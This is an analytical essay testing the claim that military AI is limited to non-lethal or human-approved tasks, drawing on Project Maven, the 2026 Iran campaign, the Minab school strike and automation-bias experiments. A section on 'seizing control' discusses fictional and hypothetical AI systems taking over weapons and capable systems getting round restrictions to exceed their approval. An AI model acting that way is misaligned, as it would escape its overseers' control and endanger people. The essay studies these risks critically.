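# Whether AI in warfare will stay limited to non-lethal tasks or tasks pre-approved by humans

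## The claim that AI in war is not machines taking over

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a video, planning a supply route or steering a missile. Much of it is not used in weapons. The Congressional Research Service told the US Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) that the Department of Defense was developing AI for intelligence collection and analysis, logistics, cyberspace operations, command and control, and several kinds of autonomous vehicle. It added that operations in Iraq and Syria already used AI algorithms meant to identify targets faster.

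Uses of that last kind cause most of the alarm, because they raise the prospect of machines deciding who dies. One reassuring reply, attributed to Clancy (2018), is that AI in war does not amount to machines taking over. The reasoning fits in four lines:

1. Whatever AI does in war is either a non-lethal task or a task that people approved beforehand.
2. If so, people still decide about killing.
3. If people still decide about killing, machines are not taking over.
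4. Therefore AI in war is not machines taking over.

The argument is valid, so a critic must reject one of its three premises. The first is a factual claim about military technology, which changes from year to year. The second, that people therefore still decide about killing, is about how armed forces make decisions. It fails if supposedly harmless work determines in practice who is attacked, or if people approve a category of target without looking at the particular target. The third depends on what "taking over" means.

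The argument also relies on two separate safeguards, that a task is non-lethal or that a human has approved it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, distinguishes military uses of AI by how lethal they are and by how much authority people delegate to the machine. A supply drone that flies itself has a lot of authority but harms nobody, while a missile that a pilot fires at a ship she has chosen is lethal but has almost no authority. The Clancy argument would allow both. It excludes only lethal tasks that nobody approved, and how much that excludes depends on what counts as lethal and what counts as approval.

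### One strike, step by step

Armed forces treat an attack as a sequence called the targeting cycle, in which they find a target, identify it, track it, choose it over others, attack it, and assess the result. Bode and Huelss, who study how autonomous weapons affect norms on the use of force, list identification, tracking, prioritisation, selection and engagement among the "critical functions" of such weapons.

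In a hypothetical case, an armed drone flies over a supply road at night. A commander wants to stop mobile rocket launchers from reaching the front, and an operator sits at a screen 200 kilometres away.

The drone first has to find something, and its camera records hours of mostly empty road. Software could scan every frame and mark whatever looks like a vehicle. The operator could watch the whole feed herself, but if she looks only at the marked frames, she never sees what the software missed.

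To identify a vehicle, the software compares its shape and heat with stored examples and returns a label with a score, such as "rocket launcher, 87 per cent". A person can check the label against other intelligence. The vehicle may be a crane lorry, which has much the same outline from above. Mistakes about who is a civilian happen most easily during identification.

Tracking software keeps the camera on the vehicle through traffic and picks it up again on the far side of a bridge. A person usually has nothing to decide at this step. But if the software picks up a different lorry after the bridge, every later step concerns the wrong vehicle.

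The screen now shows five vehicles and the drone carries two missiles, so someone has to choose which vehicles to attack. Software could rank the five by threat, distance from the front, or number of bystanders nearby. The top of that ranking is a target nomination, which is a proposal by a person or a machine to attack something. The commander can accept it, reject it, or ask why a sixth vehicle is not on the list.

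The attack takes seconds. A person could fire the missile, or the drone could release it when its software detects that the conditions for firing are met. Either way, software on the missile may steer it through the last part of its flight, a step called terminal guidance. Other software then compares images from before and after the strike to estimate the damage, and a person or a program decides whether to strike again.

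A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. Everything the software did before the missile left the drone could count as decision support. The arrangements differ at the attack step, and three phrases have become standard for describing them.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. For example, a drone shows its operator a lorry and does not attack it until she approves.

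With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a drone might display its target and give the operator ten seconds to call off the attack. If she doesn't respond in time, perhaps because she is looking at another screen, the drone fires its missile.

When a human is out of the loop, the system selects and attacks a target and no one can intervene in time, perhaps because the radio link is down or the whole sequence takes half a second.

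An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, defines it similarly, as a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Neither definition depends on how intelligent the system is, so a sophisticated analytical program that waits for an officer's approval is not an autonomous weapon. Weapons that do qualify include a crude device that fires at any matching radar signal and the drone with a human on the loop, whose operator can intervene but does not have to.

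What the US Department of Defense calls a semi-autonomous weapon falls on the other side of the line. The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Systems in the Combat Environment* (2020) gives the department's definition, under which such a weapon, once activated, is meant to engage "individual targets or target groups a human operator has selected". Because the definition includes "target groups", an operator could select a convoy without looking at every vehicle in it.

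The phrase "non-lethal task" is hard to apply to this strike. Scanning, labelling, tracking and ranking injure nobody, but together they narrow the two hundred lorries that used the road that night to the five the commander sees. If only the release of the missile counts as a lethal task, AI will appear to perform few lethal tasks almost regardless of what the software does.

"Approved beforehand" has a similar problem, because it covers two different acts. An operator may approve an attack on one identified lorry a minute before the missile is launched, which is a specific approval. Or a commander may decide at dusk that a drone can attack any rocket launcher it finds on a given road before dawn, which is an advance approval, made before anyone knows what the target will be. An autonomous weapon with nobody in the loop can therefore satisfy the wording of the Clancy argument, provided that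 somebody authorised its mission.

### A description of 2018, or a forecast

People can mean three things when they say that AI in war is not machines taking over. They may be describing armed forces as they were in 2018. They may be predicting that AI will stay limited to non-lethal tasks or tasks pre-approved by humans. Or they may mean that "takeover" is the wrong word for what is happening, however much work the machines do.

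The claim was well supported as a description of military AI at the time. Thomas Russell, the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for research and technology, said of AI, "It's not residing in our platforms currently", and added that what people called AI was just good data analytics, according to the U.S. Army's *Artificial intelligence likely to help shape future battlefield, says Army vice chief*. The algorithms in Iraq and Syria and Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to drone footage, also support the claim, because they sorted and labelled data while people fired the weapons.

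This evidence comes from official American sources, and Russell was speaking for only one service. Some weapons of the time also fit the description barely or not at all. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose book *Army of None* appeared that spring, gave the example of an anti-ship missile programmed to select its own targets, and The Economist's review of the book, *Once were warriors*, repeated it. A crew that launches such a missile has approved the launch but not an attack on a particular ship. The 2018 description therefore holds well for AI in the narrow sense of machine learning, but it holds for weapons in general only if launching a weapon counts as approving whatever target it then selects.

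As a forecast, the claim is much weaker, and the doubts came from inside the US military. Russell himself expected AI in the weapons of the future. Asked for one word to explain the "third offset", a Pentagon programme for keeping a technological lead over rivals, he chose "speed" and said that whoever acts first on the battlefield wins. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* quotes an August 2018 Pentagon strategy document describing technologies that would make it possible to build and deploy systems able to "independently select and attack targets with lethal force". That June, Heins (2018), an Air Force major at the Naval War College, had gone further in *Letting Go of the Loop*, arguing that people would have to leave the loop.

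After reports of AI-powered autonomous tanks caused alarm, the Department of Defense reassured the public that humans would always make the final decision on whether a lethal robot fires, according to The Irish Times' *More bad press for killer robots*. The word "always" makes this a promise about the future, which needs something to uphold it, such as a law, a treaty, a technical barrier or a military reason to keep people involved. The fact that software in 2018 mostly sorted images provides none of these. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) described operators as still generally in the loop but increasingly moving on the loop, with AI taking on more of the responsibility. This is one military theorist's reading of the trend, not a measurement, though Heins had recommended moving in that direction.

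### Reassurance and worry in the same year

James Andrew Lewis, a senior vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes an argument similar in spirit to Clancy's in his 2018 essay *Waiting for Skynet*. He calls AI a tool and autonomous devices "something of an illusion". He argues that humans write algorithms and will decide what those algorithms do and how to use them. He has little patience with the fear of killer robots, and says that if the choice is between sending people and sending robots into combat, he would send the robots.

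Much of his support comes from economics. Mainframe computers replaced rows of office clerks who worked adding machines, and those clerks found other work. The average vehicle on American roads was 12 years old, so even if fully autonomous cars went on sale tomorrow, they might need a decade to become the majority. These are fair points about jobs and how quickly civilian vehicles are replaced, but they have little bearing on who selects a target, because an autonomous weapon can make a lethal choice before an armed force has replaced most of its equipment.

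The point about authorship bears more directly on war, but it also applies to a drone that hunts with nobody watching, because humans wrote that software too. If writing the software is enough to show that humans decide, then humans decide in every case, and the argument is equally reassuring whether or not anybody approved the attack. Human authorship is also less direct in systems that learn from examples. People choose the data and the goal, but the training process produces the rule for distinguishing a rocket launcher from a crane lorry. Lewis does qualify his argument, accepting that machines will eventually think and that the past does not always predict the future.

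Other writers have gone after the word "tool". Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of arguments against worrying about AI, includes the claim that AI can remain a mere assistant, as satellite navigation is for a driver. His answer is that the boundary between a tool and an independent agent is fuzzy and will probably shift as the tool gains capabilities. The drone shows how that could go. A program that labels vehicles becomes one that ranks them, then one that recommends a missile for each, and no single upgrade looks like a transfer of power. (Yampolskiy declares an interest: as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished.)

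Bode and Huelss raise a different objection, which is that besides being tools, autonomous weapons shape what people regard as an appropriate use of force. Suppose the operator on the supply road has worked for a year with software that identifies a launcher in two seconds. A colleague who wants ten minutes to check may now seem obstructive, although ten minutes used to be normal. The strike then involves less human judgement, even though no rule has changed.

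Other analysts in 2018 took the worries more seriously than Lewis did. One was Lawrence Lewis (a different Lewis), who wrote *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The report begins by observing that military uses of AI and autonomy had already created considerable controversy and strong concerns. Scharre was more worried still. In a talk that May, recorded in the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), he said the basic question was whether machines should be allowed to make life-and-death decisions "outside of human control".

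The Economist reports that Scharre distinguished weapons with narrow autonomy, which do one specific task better than people can, from future systems with general AI, then perhaps 20 years away. The anti-ship missile is a narrow weapon, with no wishes or plans. On his account, generals already foresaw fighting too fast for people to follow, and narrow autonomy is enough for that, so his worry did not depend on general AI.

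### Seizing control and handing it over

"Machines taking over" can mean that a system acts against the people who are supposed to command it, as in films. It can also mean that people hand decisions over to machines, one task at a time or all at once, and the machines do exactly what their owners wanted. James Lewis was mostly arguing against the first idea and Scharre mostly was not, which explains much of their disagreement.

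Science fiction tends to blur the difference between machines seizing power and humans handing it to them. *The General Is a Robot* (Wolverton, 2018), a review of Scharre's book, opens with the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which the United States gives a supercomputer control of its strategic arsenal. The computer proves to be self-aware, joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and fires nuclear weapons to enforce its rule. It can do this because the government has already given it the weapons. Lewis's essay, published by CSIS, mocks Skynet, the network in the *Terminator* films. In his summary, Skynet overpowers humanity by "using its autonomous control over weapons", and somebody must have given it that control.

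The Clancy argument, that machines act only with human permission, is a direct reply to the fear that they will act without it and seize control. It was convincing for the image-sorting software of 2018, since a program that labels lorries and cannot fire anything has no obvious route to power. But the argument assumes that a system keeps to what people have approved, and a machine that seized control would by definition be exceeding its approval. The assumption is safe for simple software, but it is open to question for systems capable enough to find their own way around a restriction.

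The argument is hardly relevant to the fear that people will hand lethal decisions to machines, because the handover is itself something people approve. If a government fields a drone that picks its own targets, and a commander authorises its patrol, the drone is doing a task that people approved beforehand, yet it still chooses who dies. Prior approval therefore does not rule out a takeover of this kind. Wolverton comes close to this conclusion. He sees no machine takeover yet, and he regards the surrender of lethal decisions as a choice people would be making for themselves.

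Present machines have no will of their own, which is a reason not to expect a revolt, but this has no bearing on whether a human considers a target before the missile arrives. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply to the sceptic Michael Shermer, who had argued that AI is no threat because computers lack emotions such as aggression. The reply points out that a heat-seeking missile steers left when there is something warm ahead and to the left, and that it needs no aggression to do so.

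A defender of the Clancy argument could add the premise that people will never willingly give up this kind of control. The argument needs that premise to cover people handing control to machines as well as machines seizing it. Yampolskiy lists the claim among the sceptics' arguments that he leaves for later analysis. Heins's example counts against it, since he was a serving officer who recommended handing over such control.

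People can also give up a decision while still formally approving it. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an essay by three US officers on AI in strategic decisions, begins with an imagined crisis in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024. The scene is fiction, so it isn't evidence about real governments. But even though national leaders give the approval in it, it would still be reasonable to ask how much of the decision lay with them and how much with whatever had produced their picture of the crisis.

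The remaining possibility is that the claim is about what "taking over" means. If it means only that machines seize control, the claim is true as long as military systems obey, but it is uninformative about killing, because an obedient system can kill any number of people. If it also includes humans agreeing to hand decisions to machines, someone has to check the claim at each step of the targeting cycle by establishing who looked at what, how much time they had, and what power they had to refuse.

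The law does not settle which meaning to use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that the US Law of War Manual treats humans as the primary bearers of responsibility for attacks, and that the ICRC has taken a similar position. It adds that this "presumably" implies some minimum of human involvement in the use of force. The implication is uncertain because a commander who sends out a drone can be responsible for everything it hits, including a lorry that no person chose as a target.

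## How AI moved from sorting images to proposing targets

Project Maven is an obvious test of the claim that military AI does non-lethal work, because the Pentagon has run it since April 2017 and its software now does a very different job from the one it started with. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told its history to Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) and to a former Pentagon adviser in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). One of her main sources is Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day and spoke to her every Friday for a year. His role gave him detailed knowledge of the programme, but also more reason than most to think that it worked.

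### From drone video to a map of targets

In 2017 American drones were filming far more video than anyone could watch. Manson describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Maven's publicly stated purpose was to help such analysts with computer vision, software that picks out objects in an image and names them. The team explained the idea with a film clip of James Bond riding a motorbike through a market while labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" appeared around him. The software labelled objects in drone video in the same way, and an analyst decided whether a label deserved a second look.

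The first field trial took place in Somalia, partly because a failure there would upset few people. The software examined each video frame separately and detected an object in some frames but not in others, so the labels flickered. It also labelled everything in view. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. Maven then sent someone who understood drone screening to work beside them and adjust the display. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Eventually an algorithm picked out someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. At this stage the software helped people notice more, but there was little sign of the speed that came later. Manson says the system remained "extremely shonky" for years.

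Manson disputes officials' claim in 2018 that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Cukor already wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and aim a weapon at it, and his team was also looking at putting algorithms on drones and perhaps missiles. Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary who launched the programme, told her he was pursuing two kinds of autonomy. "Autonomy at rest" meant a system that finds targets and pairs them with weapons, and "autonomy on the move" meant machines that cross the front line by themselves. If Manson is right, the software could not yet be used for targeting in 2018, but its sponsors wanted it for that purpose.

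Google was supposed to build the map, but it declined to renew its contract after its staff protested. Cukor then turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which competed with other firms and spent about six months developing a pilot that became the Maven Smart System.

The system had its first large operational test after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and found that the algorithms were poor at recognising tanks, or anything in snow. The cell gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms. Engineers retrained the algorithms overnight on pictures of the long Russian column outside Kyiv. The software then helped the Americans locate Russian equipment. They passed the locations to the Ukrainians, who decided whether to fire, sometimes within seconds.

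The Americans called these locations "points of information", a term they chose because it fell just short of the legal definition of a target. The wording mattered to Washington, which was not a party to the war, but it did not reduce the danger to a tank crew at one of those points.

By 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world, had the Maven Smart System. According to Manson, it takes in 179 data feeds, including drone and satellite images, intercepted signals and some open sources. The system can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions each would use, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging on a single screen, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Large language models, the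 kind of AI behind chatbots, scan and summarise the relevant documents.

In the supply road example, the 2017 version of Maven would have marked the video frames that contained a vehicle. Today's version could also combine the video with other intelligence, add the rocket launcher to a target list and propose a missile to strike it with. That makes it a decision-support system that produces target nominations.

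As a result, people have less to do. The system's developers, with whom Manson spent time in 2023 and 2024, counted six points where a person took part in the steps leading to a strike. Software was replacing people at three of those points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike, so anyone who checked only that step would have missed these changes.

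### When analysis feeds a strike

Defenders of these systems say that the systems are only doing analysis as long as a person decides what to do with the results. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, made this point in a video on 11 March 2026. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

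There is a good argument for treating an AI-generated target list as non-lethal. Armies have always relied on maps, photo interpreters and card indexes, and nobody considers a map lethal. An officer who receives a list of five lorries can reject all five. Calling the list lethal could even do harm, because it would let her blame the list for her own decision.

A task is better classed as lethal when its output singles out a particular person or object to attack. Counting only the release of the weapon would exempt almost any software, as the supply-road strike showed, while counting every contribution to a strike would absurdly include weather forecasts and fuel tables. A ranked list of launchers with a missile listed beside each one meets this test, but a label reading "lorry" does not. By this test, Maven's work stopped being non-lethal sometime between the Somali trial and the war in Ukraine.

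The first safeguard in the Clancy argument, that the task is non-lethal, no longer covers the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. A defender can accept this and reasonably reply that the work is still acceptable because a person approves each strike, but that reply relies entirely on the second safeguard, human approval.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. The US military said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, including Revolutionary Guard headquarters, ships, missile sites and air defences (Defense One, 2026). By 6 April, its count had passed 13,000 (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026).

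Hitting a thousand targets in 24 hours works out to one every 86 seconds, but planners had started choosing those targets much earlier. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the opening attack the result of months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. But planners also reportedly added hundreds of new locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, and somebody had to review those in a hurry.

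Officials have confirmed that AI played a part. In the March video Cooper said that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and that these could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He did not name the tools. In April he said that humans were "always in the loop in this process", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. A Central Command spokesman told Manson that the tools helped to generate "points of interest".

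The reporter Manson identified the systems as the Maven Smart System and Claude, Anthropic's language model. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons.

Claude's part is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats a claim that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported instead that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Manson similarly says that the language models do not find targets in images but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. The New York Times account also fits better with target lists that took years to compile.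 Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

Critics point to the number of strikes. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. The essay reflects the position of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Hehir argues that companies advertise precision while their products mainly deliver scale. She adds that the law is poorly prepared for this because commanders weigh civilian harm one strike at a time, so a thousand strikes that are each lawful could together kill thousands of civilians.

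Her comparison does not show how much of the increase came from AI. The war on Iran opened with bombers, ships and a long-prepared target list, and Manson herself says that the first day's thousand targets need not be due to AI. Cooper's "seconds" and Albergotti's "minutes" describe how fast staff can assemble information or a plan, not how long an officer looked at a target before approving it. Manson says that outsiders cannot judge the vetting until the military discloses that time and the number of sources it checks for each target.

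### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. Two missiles hit the school, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Just Security, in a legal analysis of the attack, reports that three hit the compound and that between 170 and 264 pupils were there at the time.

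Counts of the dead differ:

- The general prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April, as reported by DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. It consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher.
- Bloomberg's count is more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.
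- A March report by NPR, the American public broadcaster, gave at least 165 civilians killed, as carried in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).
- Iranian officials said at least 175, according to the New York Times report.
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

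The best-supported death toll is slightly above 150, including about 120 children, because the prosecutor's itemised list and Bloomberg's figures nearly agree. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many early reports described a girls' school.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to officials who described its findings to The New York Times. The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. A fence went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, all visible from space. It also had a website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

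An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

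The school was still labelled as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Central Command. Officers there used the agency's data to produce the coordinates for the missiles. The satellite imagery they relied on was about seven years old, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

Several checks might have caught the error. Intelligence officers are supposed to compare old data with recent imagery. An optional procedure called target vetting tests the underlying intelligence, but it remains unclear whether anyone started it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that study the risk to civilians, and that no member of those teams reviewed the site. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old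 intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

Accounts of AI's role have changed since March. That month, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed an ordinary human mistake. The newspaper cited the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when American aircraft killed three people because of old maps and poor intelligence work. Albergotti went further and argued that humans, not AI, were to blame. His sources said that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select long in advance, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. He also made the plausible but untested claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet would have revealed the school.

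In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Those familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said that overreliance on AI, stale intelligence, staff cuts and the rush to finalise targets had all contributed to the strike. Some personnel at Central Command had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. Staff had also used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in minutes, when it had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

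Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies.

The March and September accounts can both be true, since software can contribute to a mistake without making one itself. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. Officials now say people checked less carefully because they trusted the software to check for them, which is a form of automation bias. That account still rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report.

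No public evidence shows whether Maven or Claude nominated the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had, and in June Amnesty International USA said there was still no further information on AI's part in the decision. Even the military may find it hard to establish this. According to Hehir, when the Pentagon was asked earlier about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved.

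Whatever part AI turns out to have played, the strike casts doubt on the idea of a non-lethal task. Keeping a database entry up to date is about as far from combat as military work gets, yet a wrong entry contributed to the deaths of more than 150 people. This danger is older than AI, as the embassy bombing shows, so handing such work to software was never as safe as the label "non-lethal" suggests. Human approval also did not mean that a person had decided to kill these children, because on the evidence so far, the people who approved the attack believed the target was a naval building.

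In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's report, which is not binding. As of July, the US administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). Egypt Independent reported that investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not published them by mid-October. Sources told Bloomberg that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the findings until after the November midterm elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions meant to force the release of the findings.

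Congress also took up the wider problem at a hearing on 16 September. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, and critics said that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports part of that warning, because officials say the pace of the campaign left less time for checks. But the database entry had also stayed wrong when analysts reviewed the same building in the years before the war, without that time pressure.

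## What a human approval does when a machine proposes the target

Once software proposes targets, the Clancy argument depends on the person who approves the strike. That approval protects people on the ground only if the reviewer could have stopped the attack and would have done so if she had found a good reason. An officer who would have approved any target the software proposed is still accountable for each strike she approves, but she has no effect on who gets hit.

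### What a reviewer needs in order to say no

Suppose the software monitoring the supply road labels a crane lorry "rocket launcher, 87 per cent" and proposes a strike on it. The operator can prevent the strike if she has enough time and some information from another source, understands what the label means, and is free to refuse.

Reviewers run short of time when a machine proposes targets faster than they can examine them. A reviewer may have ten minutes for the first vehicle of the night and thirty seconds for the fortieth. Extra time also helps little if she spends it looking at the same picture.

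Independent information has to come from a source that could be wrong in a different way, such as a scout near the road. An intelligence summary based on the same drone video would not count, although it would look like confirmation on the reviewer's screen. When a system merges dozens of feeds into one display, a reviewer can easily lose track of which items are independent.

The 87 per cent figure may mean that in tests 87 out of 100 vehicles with this label were launchers. It may also be a score that the software uses to sort possible matches, not based on such tests. Even good test results may not carry over to a road full of crane lorries.

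The operator is formally free to refuse, but refusing can expose her to more blame than approving. If she spares a real launcher and it fires on a town, everyone will know it was her decision, whereas a mistaken strike on a lorry may never come to light. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note the objection that decision-support systems may worsen action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better. A queue of proposed targets could well have that effect, since approving them is the obvious way to get through it.

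### Two calculations

Both of these examples are hypothetical, and their numbers do not describe any real system.

In the first hypothetical example, a headquarters has ten reviewers on a twelve-hour shift, and its software sends them 10,000 proposals. The average time for each proposal, in seconds, is

3600 × reviewers × hours ÷ proposals = 3600 × 10 × 12 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 43.

Reviewers would have those 43 seconds only if they never ate, rested or discussed a hard case with a colleague. To give every proposal ten minutes, the headquarters would need 139 reviewers or would have to cut the list to 720 proposals. A rule that a person must approve every strike does not prevent such short reviews, because reviewers can comply with it in 43 seconds or even four. They could pass the easy cases quickly and save time for difficult ones, but they would probably use the software's own scores to decide which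 were easy.

In a second hypothetical example, software scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are valid targets. It detects 900 of the valid targets (90 per cent) but also wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless vehicles (1 per cent). Only 48 per cent of its 1,890 proposals are therefore valid. The false alarms outnumber the detected targets because the software scans so many more harmless vehicles than valid targets.

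Now a reviewer goes through the list. If she approves every valid target and rejects some of the false alarms, the share of valid targets among those she approves is

πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f(1 − c)).

Here π is the share of valid targets among everything the software scans, s is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and c is the share of false alarms that the reviewer rejects. If she rejects none, 48 per cent of approved strikes are valid, as before. If she rejects half, 495 harmless vehicles remain alongside the 900 valid targets, and the valid share rises to 65 per cent. She would have to reject about 90 per cent of the false alarms for nine in ten approved strikes to be valid.

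The result also depends heavily on where the software is used. If 10 per cent of the vehicles were launchers, as they might be in a military column, 91 per cent of the proposals would be valid before anyone checked them. An officer who learned to trust the software there would be badly wrong to trust it as much on a civilian road.

### How people respond to machine advice in experiments

Researchers can test how many false alarms people catch. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

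In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate from their model that people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they understand. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every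 round wrong.

The differences are a few percentage points, and the participants were members of the public with nobody's life at stake. A changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of how often following it does harm.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference in a simulated drone mission, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol. Participants had to say which symbol it had carried, hear a robot's opinion, answer again, and decide whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes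 could kill children. The robot's opinions were random, and it told participants that it was fallible.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. They reversed their initial decision on whether to fire about as often. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

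Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that trained personnel might behave differently. The task also tested memory, because once the symbol had disappeared, participants had nothing to check the robot against. Nobody told them how often it had been right. The study therefore fairly represents a reviewer who has no independent information, but it probably overstates how far a reviewer with other sources would defer to the machine.

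*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and only those where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

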